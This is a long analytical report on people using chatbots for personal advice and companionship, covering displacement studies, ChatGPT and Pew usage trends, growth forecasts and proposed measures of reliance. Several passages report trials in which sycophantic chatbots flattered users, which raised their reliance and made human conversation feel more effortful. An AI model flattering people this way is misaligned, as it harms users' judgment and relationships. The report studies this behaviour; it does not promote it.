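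### Weeks and months of talking to a chatbot

In the five-day study *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot every day. Afterwards they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an expert or an acquaintance. Comfort with asking people had fallen in two of the three groups. In the third group, whose chatbot had information from a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. All three groups used a chatbot, so the fall could have another cause, such as spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

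Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a longer trial with 1,364 Americans (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Over three weeks, people in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, some to a neutral one and some to one that challenged them. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people.

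That last result is compatible with the two-week break, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared two groups that both had a chatbot. Any loss of contact that both groups suffered would cancel out in the comparison, so the finding that flattery didn't reduce contact further doesn't show that chatbots leave contact unchanged.

The longest study is about companionship, not advice. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted greater emotional isolation later, measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected later. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

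Other evidence on heavy use is hard to interpret for the same reason. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a research summary published by an app maker, describes the four-week trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and socialised less, but the kind of chatbot researchers assigned them made no significant difference. The heavier users may already have been losing touch with others.

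A general decline in conversation wouldn't prove displacement either, because people were already talking less before chatbots became popular. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports an analysis of audio recordings from over 2,000 people. Between 2005 and 2019, the average number of words a person spoke per day fell by 338 each year, a total drop of 28%.

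### Friends, therapists, doctors, clergy and search engines

Chatbots may replace conversations with friends and relatives sooner than conversations with romantic partners. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined raising it with the person they would normally ask. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough, and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort. Both effects were larger when that person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

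A chatbot can also help someone have a conversation they had been avoiding. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who talked to AI about something irrelevant. But a chatbot may be less helpful when it replaces a person. In a trial reported in the same article, university students' loneliness fell most when they were assigned to interact with another student, while a supportive chatbot did no better than writing in a journal.

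The evidence on whether chatbots replace therapists comes mostly from people's descriptions of their own use. In Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025), 9% of British adults aged 16 to 75 said they had used AI in the same way as a therapist or counsellor. Many of them may never have had a therapist to replace. Young adults with AI companions, interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), used them between therapy sessions, to keep up with treatment or to gradually need less therapy. The paper also cites earlier work in which people replaced their therapist with an AI companion or lost the motivation to look for a therapist.

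Even if many people were using chatbots instead of free advisers on debt, housing and benefits, the shift would be hard to see. According to AdviceUK, 31% of people who had sought such advice had at least one problem for which they got no help, were still waiting, or had waited over a month. In AdviceUK's survey of its own members, half of those that responded had turned people away over the past year for lack of capacity. If a chatbot user leaves the queue, someone else takes their place, and the advisers stay just as busy. More UK adults would also follow an advice service than AI if the two disagreed (47% against 12%).

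A chatbot might persuade one person to skip a doctor's appointment and another to have a lump examined. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, 67% of respondents trusted chatbots for health information, but that figure doesn't show which outcome is more common. Researchers could find out by recording appointments in a trial, as long as patients could get one when they wanted it.

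There is even less evidence on clergy. Three in ten American adults told Barna that AI's spiritual advice was as trustworthy as a pastor's, but the churchgoers among them may see their pastors as often as before.

Chatbots probably replace search engines more than any other adviser, since people now ask ChatGPT many questions they used to type into Google. Replacing a search doesn't take away a conversation with another person, although someone who might once have compared several websites may now read a single answer. Neither the Korean survey nor *Tailored to you* listed search engines among the possible advisers. A woman who used to look up her symptoms on Google and now asks Gemini would therefore seem to have gained an adviser, even though she has only replaced one website with another.

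## How fast has this use grown?

The share of Americans who use chatbots has grown by about 30% a year since 2024, and messages to ChatGPT grew about five- or sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025. Neither Pew nor OpenAI has published comparable figures over time for personal guidance. The number of people asking for it has very probably risen along with the number of chatbot users, but there is little evidence that these requests make up a growing share of their messages.

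The volume of guidance-seeking is the product of three factors:

guidance messages = users × messages per user × share of messages that ask for guidance

Growth in users, messages per user and the share of messages seeking guidance also multiplies. In a hypothetical example, if users rise by 40%, messages per user by 20% and the share by 10%, guidance messages rise by 85% (1.4 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.85). The number of messages about a topic can also grow quickly while the topic's share stays the same. If relationships had held at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages from June 2024 to June 2025, people would still have sent five or six times as many messages about them.

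### More users

Pew has the longest series on American users. The table combines three of its questions, from the full results that Gottfried and colleagues published.

| Survey | ChatGPT | Any chatbot | Interact with AI at least several times a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 18% | | |
| February 2024 | 23% | | 22% |
| August 2024 | | 33% | 27% |
| February 2025 | 34% | | |
| June 2025 | | | 31% |
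| February 2026 | 44% | 49% | 36% |

ChatGPT use rose 11 percentage points in the year to February 2025 and 10 points in the following year. Its proportional growth slowed from 48% to 29%.

For the 2026 figures in the first two columns, Pew changed "have you ever used" to "do you ever use" and stopped limiting the question to people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The first change should lower the 2026 figure. The second could raise it, but only slightly, since few people who have heard nothing about chatbots will say they use one. The true rise in chatbot use is therefore probably a little larger than the 16 points in the table.

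The third question kept its wording, although in 2026 Pew dropped a definition of AI from the question just before it. The third question covers any AI that people notice, including in search engines, so it can't measure chatbot use. But its figure rose by a third between August 2024 and February 2026, so new wording alone is unlikely to explain the rise in the other two.

Pew has published results on adults' use of chatbots for emotional support or advice from only one survey, in February 2026. In that survey, a fifth of chatbot users, or 10% of all adults, did so. As an illustration, if the same share of chatbot users had done so in August 2024, they would have made up about 7% of adults.

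ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users worldwide in mid-2025, according to UNU. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that "more than 1 billion people" used it, but didn't say whether that meant per week. If it did, the number of weekly users grew by a little over 40% in about a year. If it meant per month, weekly users grew by less.

Some other growth figures are hard to believe. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* reports that AI adoption among American adults rose 10 points in one month, to 54% in January 2026. Pew's chatbot figure took a year and a half to rise 16 points, so this jump probably comes from a change in the sample or the question.

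### More messages from each user

OpenAI found in its June 2026 report on adoption that ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started, and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

These figures cover only new users. OpenAI sampled 0.1% of accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and followed them until 31 May. Accounts opened after early December were less than six months old when the data ended, so the six-month figures must come from people who joined in roughly the first seven weeks. The evidence on longer-standing users is older. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) grouped users by sign-up date, going back to early 2023, and found that daily messages per active user had grown in every group.

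For the June 2026 report, OpenAI also excluded people who sent nothing in the four weeks after signing up. It doesn't say whether people who quit later count as sending zero messages or drop out of the average. If they drop out, the 50% applies only to those who stayed. OpenAI also counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, a number that can't go down, so the doubling of tasks is less impressive than it sounds.

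The doubling still matters for personal guidance because a woman who joins ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet may ask it about her landlord or her marriage a few months later. OpenAI sorted the tasks into 53 categories but did not say which ones people take up later, so its report can't show how often this happens.

The figures also don't show that the average user sends more messages than a year ago. People who joined earlier send more, but millions of new users are joining and send few messages at first. Calculating a current average would require a current total, and in 2026 PYMNTS was still quoting the July 2025 figure of 2.5 billion messages a day.

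In the year before that, personal messages grew about eightfold and work messages more than threefold, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the 2025 ChatGPT study. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* gives the personal share of messages as 53% in June 2024 and over 70% in June 2025. From these figures, total messages grew an estimated 4.7-fold (using work messages, 3 × 0.47 ÷ 0.30) to 6.1-fold (using personal messages, 8 × 0.53 ÷ 0.70).

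It is unclear how much of that growth came from new users and how much from people sending more messages each. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT rose by about half in the year to February 2025. If the number of users worldwide had also risen by half, the average user would have had to send nearly four times as many messages to account for the growth. More likely, the number of users grew faster outside the United States, since OpenAI reports the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia.

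### The share that asks for guidance

The third factor is the most important for this subject, but it has the weakest published data. Version 3.0 of OpenAI Signals, the company's monthly statistics, covers July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo gives the shares for the first and last months.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
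| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Seeking information, self-expression and other (by subtraction) | 24.3% | 37.1% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic of ChatGPT use every month since March 2025, mainly because writing's share fell. The share for practical guidance rose two percentage points, which may not reflect any change in how people use ChatGPT for guidance.

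Part of the rise comes from the fall in technical help. OpenAI said in its May 2026 update that its coding agent, Codex, was probably drawing technical work away, and Signals does not include Codex. When programming questions leave the sample, every other topic's share goes up. As a share of everything except technical help, practical guidance fell from 30.2% to 29.5%.

The table also compares a July with a September, which fall in different parts of the school year. Practical guidance includes tutoring, which was about a tenth of messages in the 2025 study. In Rutgers University's American panel, questions about schoolwork climb in late August, fall by half over the winter break and decline in the summer. If tutoring were two percentage points higher in September than in July, that would account for the whole rise.

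The fall in work-related messages is much larger. It also appears in earlier releases. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) described the first release as showing a steady decline from July 2024 to December 2025. Personal messages rose from 48.4% to 67.8% of all messages, a relative increase of 40%. If personal guidance had remained a constant share of personal messages, its share of all messages would also have grown by 40%.

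That assumption is doubtful, because practical guidance as a whole grew by only 8%, and much of the growth in personal use may have been in making pictures. Some of the fall in work messages may also come from people moving their work to Codex or to an employer's account, neither of which Signals covers. If a man moves his coding to Codex but still asks ChatGPT about his divorce, a larger share of the messages Signals covers will be about divorce, even if he asks about it no more often than before.

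OpenAI publishes no separate monthly figures for relationships and personal reflection, the label closest to this subject, and reports it only as part of "self-expression". The company could release the separate figures without classifying any new messages.

According to Rijo's summary, people now use ChatGPT more for chatting. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, puts information-seeking at about one in five messages, nearly level with writing. Subtracting the other topics leaves roughly 16% of messages in September 2026 for self-expression and the "other" category combined. The share about relationships must be well below that.

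Southern also writes that information-seeking rose by less than earlier data had suggested. The 2025 study found a rise of ten points in a year. In version 3.0, information-seeking, self-expression and "other" gained 12.8 points combined, so if information-seeking gained less than ten, the other two together gained more than 2.8. Some of that gain could come from people talking about their relationships, or just saying hello.

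### Did the kind of user change?

The mix of people using ChatGPT has changed since 2024, which could alter the share of use devoted to guidance even if no individual changed their habits. According to Rijo, users with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. Over the same period, the share from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people over 65 tripled to 2.7%.

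Pew's figures for American chatbot users allow a rough estimate of the effect. Among these users, 23% of women and 16% of men use chatbots for emotional support or advice, so the shift towards women would raise the overall rate by about 0.7 points. The rate is 30% for users under 30 and 21% for those aged 30 to 49, so replacing the lost young users with people in their thirties and forties would lower it by about 0.8 points.

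The two changes cancel out. This estimate mixes shares of people with shares of messages, and American rates with worldwide users. But the effects are so small that better data would probably not show the changing mix of users to be a major cause of growth.

### Two OpenAI series that don't join up

The 2025 study and the newer Signals data cannot be joined into a single trend. Personal messages were over 70% of the total in the study in June 2025, but 67.8% in version 3.0 of Signals in September 2026. Information-seeking was 24% of conversations in July 2025, according to Tech Digest, and is now about one in five messages. Joining the two series would suggest that both shares peaked in mid-2025, yet both rise within each series.

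OpenAI used the same classifier instructions for both, so they can't explain the gaps. The sampling does differ, and the Signals method gives long conversations more weight. If work conversations tend to be long and quick look-ups short, Signals would show more work and less information-seeking than the study did, which it does. The study's work share for June 2024 was 47%, and version 3.0 has 51.6% for July. This explanation is unconfirmed because OpenAI hasn't published conversation lengths by topic.

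Another possible cause is that Signals leaves out people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. If OpenAI reapplies that rule with each release, the figures for July 2024 can change years later as more people delete their accounts or opt out. The sample has also grown from 100,000 messages a month in version 1.0 to a million in version 3.0, so small monthly changes are more likely to be noise in the older files.

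A change within one version is therefore much better evidence of growth than a difference between two versions. Seasonal topics should also be compared in the same month of each year. Comparing September 2025 with September 2026 would be a fairer test of growth in practical guidance than the comparison most headlines used.

### Why 1.9% and 15% are not a trend

The 1.9% in the 2025 study and the 15% in the leaked OpenAI document do not establish an eightfold rise, because they measure different things. The first is the share of messages about relationships and feelings, while the second is the share of conversations seeking life advice of any kind. By Faisal's account, more than half of those conversations were not about interpersonal problems.

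The Signals data give another reason to reject the comparison. If the relationships label had grown to 15% of messages, it would take up almost all of the 16% left for self-expression and "other", leaving only about 1% for all greetings, games, role-play, questions about ChatGPT itself and messages too vague to classify.

A smaller rise is possible. The share of messages about relationships could have doubled or tripled since the 2025 study without this appearing in any published figure, because the interpersonal half of the leaked figure, about 7%, would fit within the 16%.

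Anthropic's 2.9% and 6% don't form a reliable trend either, because the two studies used different definitions and covered mostly different people. PYMNTS reports that Claude had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, after growing by about 640% in a year. At that rate, it had fewer than 8 million a year earlier, so at least 86% of its 2026 users were new.

### Surveys that asked twice

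A pollster could avoid most of these problems by asking a random sample the same question about personal advice every year. Pew's question on emotional support or advice is a good candidate. At Pew's usual sample size, a second survey could reliably detect a rise from 10% to 12% of adults.

Zheng and colleagues asked about moral advice twice, six months apart, but they didn't publish the share of people who ask chatbots for it, so their results don't show whether this use has grown either.

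In Britain, Ipsos found 18% using AI for advice on personal problems in 2025, and Opinium found 21% using chatbots for "personal guidance" about 15 months later, in October 2026. The three-point difference may not reflect real growth, because the pollsters used different panels and questions, and a change of wording can easily move a result by more than three points. If the rise is real, it was slow compared with the growth in users.

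### Which factor did most

Personal messages to ChatGPT grew about eightfold between June 2024 and June 2025. Most of that growth came from a five- or sixfold increase in total messages, while the shift from work to personal use contributed a factor of only about 1.3. Messages seeking personal guidance probably also grew about eightfold, unless their share of personal messages changed sharply.

There is fairly strong evidence that use for practical guidance grew mainly because the total number of messages grew, since its share of messages has barely moved in 27 months. The evidence is weaker for relationships and feelings. If their share had risen from 1.9% to 7%, that increase would be proportionally larger than the growth in users since mid-2025, which was at most about 40%. For both kinds of use, it is uncertain whether more of the added messages came from new users or from existing users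 sending more. The 2025 study found that people in every sign-up group were sending more messages than before, but OpenAI's June 2026 figures on messages per user cover only recently opened accounts.

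## How far could this use grow in the next few years?

If chatbots keep spreading as they have since 2024 and a fifth of users still turn to them for emotional support or advice, about 13% or 14% of American adults will use them this way in early 2028, up from 10% in February 2026. If a third of users do, the figure will be 21% to 23%. Both results are illustrations, because they rest on two surveys of chatbot use and one of emotional support. In the closest published forecast, which is about companionship, experts expect the share of adults who use AI for company every day to rise from 6% in mid-2025 to 10% by the end of 2027.

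### What a panel of experts expects

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions and checks them against events. It runs a panel called LEAP, made up of 339 experts including computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The Institute also asks its questions of members of the public and of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

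In autumn 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) asked all three groups what proportion of American adults would report using AI for companionship at least once a day by 1 January of 2028, 2031 and 2041. The researchers gave everyone the same starting point, a July 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre linked to the Associated Press, in which 6% of adults said they used AI for companionship daily and 16% said they had ever used it that way. Each participant gave a middle estimate and a range.

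| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Range a typical expert gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% to 15% | 7% to 15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11% to 25% | 10% to 25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16% to 40% | 15% to 45% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers, while the median member of the public expected 20% in 2040. A tenth of the experts expected more than 60% by then.

The experts' median forecasts rise by about 1.6 percentage points a year throughout. In relative terms, that is growth of 23% a year up to 2028 and 7% a year in the 2030s. Chatbot use in Pew's surveys has been growing by about 30% a year, so the median expert expected companionship use to grow more slowly than chatbot use has.

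The outcome will depend heavily on which poll the Institute uses. The question asks about companionship, but the rules for settling it accept polls that ask about "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". A poll that listed all four would get a higher figure than AP-NORC's even if nobody had changed their habits. The effect could be large, since 4% of Pew's respondents in February 2026 said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

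Polls also differ on how many people use AI for companionship. AP-NORC found that 16% had ever done so, while Pew found 4% seven months later. Pew didn't ask about daily use, so its survey couldn't settle the question. But if a pollster with similar results did ask, the daily figure would be below 4%, and the forecast of 10% would look far too high.

The forecast has also lost detail as others repeated it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as the share of adults who will "use an AI companion daily", which sounds like a dedicated app. The report's preceding item gives the panel's forecast for AI-assisted work hours in 2030 as 80%, but Murphy and colleagues reported 18%.

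None of the forecasts covers people seeking guidance from chatbots. A man who asks ChatGPT every day for a month whether to accept a redundancy offer would not count toward the companionship forecasts unless he thinks of those chats as company. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute has started asking its panel to update old answers, beginning with one about AI's overall impact on society. If the Institute also asked for updated answers on companionship, it could add a question about personal decisions.

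### Fitting a curve to two surveys

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the people who are willing to adopt them run out. Forecasters often describe this with an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here p(t) is the share of people using the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. The number b sets how fast the curve climbs, and a sets where it starts. Growth at any moment is b × p × (1 − p/K), so it depends on how many people already use the technology and how many potential users are left. Current users matter because they show the technology to others. Growth is fastest when use reaches half the ceiling.

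Two surveys are enough to draw the curve once somebody has chosen a ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

ln(p / (K − p)) = a + bt

Gottfried and colleagues report that 33% of American adults had used a chatbot in August 2024 and that 49% used one in February 2026. The calculation below uses a ceiling of 100% and measures time in years from August 2024.

- In August 2024, ln(33/67) = −0.708, which is a.
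- In February 2026, a year and a half later, ln(49/51) = −0.040.
- The slope b is therefore (0.708 − 0.040) / 1.5 = 0.445 a year.
- In February 2028, t is 3.5, so a + bt = −0.708 + 0.445 × 3.5 = 0.85.
- The share is then 1 / (1 + e^−0.85), or about 70%.

With a ceiling of 70%, the same steps give a steeper slope (0.64) and a lower result, about 63%. The table also shows results for a ceiling of 55% and for two more dates.

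| Ceiling | February 2027 | February 2028 | February 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 54% | 55% |
| 70% | 57% | 63% | 68% |
| 100% | 60% | 70% | 85% |

All three curves fit both of Pew's results exactly, so we can't tell from those results which ceiling is right. A third survey in February 2027, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, would easily distinguish 53% from 60% but would hardly distinguish 57% from 60%. By 2030 the lowest and highest curves are 30 points apart.

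Pew's change of wording adds uncertainty, because the 2024 figure of 33% would probably have been a little lower with the 2026 wording. If the 2026 wording would have produced 30% in 2024, the curve with a ceiling of 100% would reach 74% in February 2028 instead of 70%.

### Choosing a ceiling

Pew asked the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots how likely they were to start within 12 months, and their answers are the best clue to the ceiling on use. Of these non-users, 40% said "not at all likely" and another 27% said "not too likely". If no one in either group ever started, the ceiling would be about 66% of adults. If only the "not at all likely" group never started, it would be about 80%.

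The same answers can be used to roughly check the curve's first year. About 5% of non-users said they were extremely or very likely to start, and 16% said somewhat likely. If all of them did and no current user stopped, use would reach about 60% in February 2027, which matches the curve with a 100% ceiling. Many people who call something "somewhat likely" never do it, but some who call it unlikely will start, perhaps because a new phone comes with a chatbot.

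One of the Institute's forecasters compared AI companions with Facebook. By the forecaster's figures, Facebook use peaked at 72% in 2015, and about half of adults used it daily in 2021. The comparison makes a ceiling near 70% plausible for a free product that people use on their phones, although chatbots have more uses than a social network.

Other surveys suggest that a 55% ceiling is too low, and that even 70% may be. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 38% of adults had never used AI for personal activities by November 2025, down from roughly half in April, so about 62% had used it. In May 2026, Edison Research at SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reported that 65% had used an AI platform in the past week. On the curve with a 70% ceiling, Pew's measure doesn't reach 65% until late 2028.

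Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found lower use. In its March poll, 50% had used an AI service in the past week. The two surveys were taken two months apart, and the 15-point gap between them is twice the gap between the 70% and 100% curves in 2028.

Adoption also doesn't rise as smoothly as the curves do. NORC found a rise between April and August 2025 and then no change until November. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports that weekly users increased by 36 million in the three months to May 2026, or about 13 percentage points. The curve with a 100% ceiling rises by less than three points in three months. Google's Gemini grew most, from 25% to 38% of adults, while ChatGPT went from 36% to 43%. Some of Gemini's growth may have come from people starting to notice and report a feature that Google had added to a product they already used.

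More surveys with the same wording would help. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a probability sample of 2,015 adults, surveyed in October 2026, as the first wave of a monthly series with fixed core questions. A year of results would provide 12 points for fitting a curve instead of two. They can't be combined with the March poll, because Epoch AI changed "past week" to "past 7 days" and shortened the scale for days of use.

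### From chatbots to emotional support

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 20% of chatbot users turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. The first column below shows the projected number of users multiplied by that fraction. The second shows the result if the fraction rose to a third. Both are illustrations for February 2028.

| Ceiling for chatbot use | Adults using chatbots | Support or advice, if a fifth of users | Support or advice, if a third of users |
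|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 13% | 21% |
| 100% | 70% | 14% | 23% |

The fraction matters most for this forecast. Raising it from a fifth to a third adds eight or nine points, while raising the ceiling from 70% to 100% adds only one or two.

The fraction could easily fall. Most people who don't use chatbots yet are over 50, and only about one in ten users over 50 asks for emotional support or advice. If all the new users on the 100% curve asked at that rate, they would add only two points, and the total in 2028 would be 12% instead of 14%.

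It could also rise, because frequent AI users use it for more personal things. In Elon University's poll, 66% of daily AI users were AI companion users, compared with 49% of those who use AI a few times a week, 35% a few times a month and 30% a few times a year.

This effect is too small to raise Pew's 20% to a third. About half of Pew's chatbot users use one daily, a fifth several times a week and the rest less often. If the daily group grew to 65% of users, with 15% using chatbots several times a week and 20% less often, the share with some personal or social use would rise from about 52% to 57% at Elon's rates. The same proportional rise would take Pew's 20% to about 22%. Even this estimate assumes that frequent use leads to personal use, but some people may use AI daily because they already wanted it for personal things.

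The fraction would reach a third only if people started bringing chatbots problems that they now keep to themselves or take elsewhere. It is already about a third in the study Gawel describes, but that study counted any help with mental health, which probably explains most of the difference from Pew's 20%.

### How the same method would have done on online dating

Online dating is a useful comparison because it is also a private use of technology that people were once embarrassed to admit. In Pew's telephone surveys, the share of American adults who said they had used a dating site or app rose from 11% in spring 2013 to 15% in summer 2015.

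A curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, predicts about 27% for October 2019 and 36% for July 2022. Pew found 30% both times. The first prediction was close, but the second was six points too high because growth had stopped.

Using newer data would have made the forecast worse. A curve fitted to the 2015 and 2019 results would have predicted about 43% for 2022, which was 13 points too high, because growth looked fastest just before it ended. Part of the increase between 2015 and 2019 may not have been real, since Pew had switched from telephone interviews to an online panel, where people may admit to more.

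Online dating probably levelled off because most adults are in a lasting relationship and have no use for it. Forecasters would have had to work out that limit from who needs a dating app, because nobody could have seen it in the first two surveys.

It is harder to guess how many people might eventually ask chatbots for advice. Almost everyone faces difficult decisions about family, money or health, so the need is wider than for dating. But people who already have someone they trust may never want a second adviser. One of the Institute's forecasters thought AI companionship would level off at about a quarter of adults, because that is the share who go to therapy. Murphy and colleagues note that the forecaster may have meant a survey in which 23% had received counselling or prescription medication for their mental health, so the share in therapy is probably lower. The forecast may also be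 too low, since a free chatbot could attract many people who would never see a therapist.

We can't infer the limit from the speed of early adoption either. According to Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report*, Americans have taken up AI about twice as fast as they took up smartphones in the late 2000s. That is evidence of a steep curve, with a high b, but such a curve can level off at 40% as easily as at 90%.

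### What could push use up

If people in their twenties keep asking chatbots for support as they age, the habit will spread slowly through the population. About 3% of adults die every two years, and slightly more people turn 18. If new adults ask for support at the same rate as today's adults under 30 (20%), those who die had asked at the same rate as today's over-65s (2%), and everyone else keeps their present habits, the share of adults who ask would rise by about half a percentage point in two years and about four points by 2040.

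The ageing of today's young adults therefore can't raise daily use of AI for companionship to the 30% that the experts forecast for 2040. In the AP-NORC poll, 25% of adults under 30 had ever used AI for companionship. If the whole population had used it at that rate, and the share of those users who did so daily were the same as among all adults who had tried it, about 9% of people would use it daily. To reach 30%, people of every age would have to use AI for companionship far more than young adults do now. Some of the experts pointed to heavy use by teenagers as a sign of what is coming, but in Pew's surveys teenagers were less likely than adults under 30 to have used chatbots for emotional support.

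**Memory, voice and devices.** Many of the experts with high forecasts expected assistants that remember the user, hold a natural conversation and are available in cars, glasses and kitchens. One of these experts already had all three, and didn't use them for companionship but missed them when they weren't there. Gottfried and colleagues found that 35% of adults own a smart speaker, so the equipment is common.

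There is little evidence that these features increase personal use. In the British trial of chatbot advice, giving the chatbot personal information about the user made people slightly more likely to follow its advice, but the trial didn't measure whether they came back more often. OpenAI and MIT found more emotion in voice conversations than in typed ones, probably because people who want emotional conversations choose voice.

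**Unmet need.** People in distress who can't see a professional have a strong reason to use a free chatbot. According to Gawel, almost half of adults with severe psychological distress who use generative AI turn to it for help, compared with nearly a third of all users. If therapy and legal advice became more expensive, or waiting lists longer, more people would probably turn to chatbots. No published study has tracked whether chatbot use changes with these prices or waiting times.

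Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. People who found it useless have probably stopped asking, so the figure overstates how helpful chatbots are, but it suggests that current users will continue. A woman who got a clear explanation of her blood test may next ask about her mother's care.

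Users see much less benefit to their personal lives than to their knowledge. In Pew's February survey, 58% of chatbot users said chatbots help how informed they are, but only 16% said the same about their happiness. On relationships with other people, 13% said chatbots help and 15% said they hurt. Most saw no effect on their happiness or relationships.

### What could hold it back

Part of the growth since 2024 came from people hearing about chatbots for the first time, and that source is running out. The share of adults who had heard nothing about them fell from 28% in August 2024 to 13% in February 2026. Among those who had heard of chatbots, the share who used them rose from about 46% to 56%. If it had stayed at 46%, total use would have risen to only about 40%, so wider awareness explains roughly seven of the 16 points of growth. If everyone had heard of chatbots and the share using them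 stayed the same, total use would be 56%. Any growth beyond that has to come from people who know about chatbots and have so far chosen not to use them.

Non-users' main reasons, lack of interest and worries about privacy and accuracy, aren't easy to remove, though better models may deal with the worries about accuracy. Privacy is likely to matter even more for personal questions, since marriage and debt are among the things people least want a company to know about, and 71% of all adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Only 3% of non-users said that fear of being judged was a major reason, so a fading stigma, which some of the experts were counting on, would bring in few new users, though it might change what existing users ask.

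Public opinion could also slow growth. Pew Research Center found doubts about chatbots for lonely or depressed people, and 63% of adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues said AI is advancing too quickly. Such views could lead to restrictions, particularly after the suicides that one expert said may be connected to AI companions.

The experts as a group didn't expect regulation to matter much. Murphy and colleagues asked them what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each of several obstacles had significantly slowed AI adoption. The median answers were 30% to 35% for regulation and for cultural resistance, and 20% to 25% for a backlash over problems such as AI replacing human company. But those questions covered AI adoption in general, including in business. A government could limit companion apps, or advice to minors, without affecting the office software that makes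 up much of AI use.

Companies could also make their chatbots more willing to disagree, or quicker to refer people to a professional. In the *Science* experiments on sycophancy, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side than to one that criticised them. Franker chatbots might therefore get fewer repeat visits, though the comparison overstates the drop if companies aim for a neutral tone rather than a critical one. Total use would also fall less if only one company made the change, because users who miss the flattery could switch to a rival.

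## Which measurements would show that society is coming to rely on chatbots?

The clearest signs would be a fall in the share of people who check a chatbot's advice before acting on it, and a rise in the share who struggle to decide without it. No regular survey or company report tracks either. Regularly published figures, such as the number of chatbot users and the topics of their messages, don't measure how much weight people give the answers.

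### Why more use is not enough

Surveys of how often people ask chatbots for advice can give the wrong picture of who relies on them most. A woman who asks a chatbot about her landlord ten times a month, but always calls her brother before doing anything, relies on it little. A man who asks one question a year, about whether to take his pension as a lump sum, and then does what the chatbot recommends has relied on it for one of the biggest decisions of his life.

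Two trials also suggest that the amount of use is a poor guide to reliance. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI for two weeks, loneliness fell most among those who had held an account longest. The time they normally spent with AI each day made no difference. In the four-week MIT Media Lab trial that OpenAI describes, people who had non-personal conversations, for example about remote work, tended to become more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, especially if they used it heavily. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use. Counting personal conversations could therefore miss some people who are becoming dependent.

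A good indicator needs a question with fixed wording, a baseline, a date for the next measurement, and a threshold, chosen in advance, that would change a sceptic's mind. Without that threshold, people can read almost any result as confirming what they already thought.

If Elon University repeated its survey and the share of AI companion users who would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot rose from 24% to 27%, that would not show that reliance had grown. With about 1,000 people in each survey, even perfectly random samples could differ by nearly four points by chance.

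The size of the group being asked can also change. If new users raised the companion group from 27% to 40% of adult internet users, the headline figure, the share of that group who would miss it a lot, could fall from 24% to 20%. But the people who would miss it a lot would have grown from about 6% to 8% of adult internet users. Pollsters should therefore report these results as shares of all adults.

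### Eight indicators and what would count as a signal

The changes in the last column are judgements. Each is meant to be too large for chance or a small change in the sample to explain.

| Indicator | Best current value | Source | Main weakness | Change that would count as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First port of call | 26% of young South Korean jobseekers turn to AI first when troubled | Jinhaksa Catch, reported by 김 | One country and one age group | AI overtakes friends in a random sample of adults |
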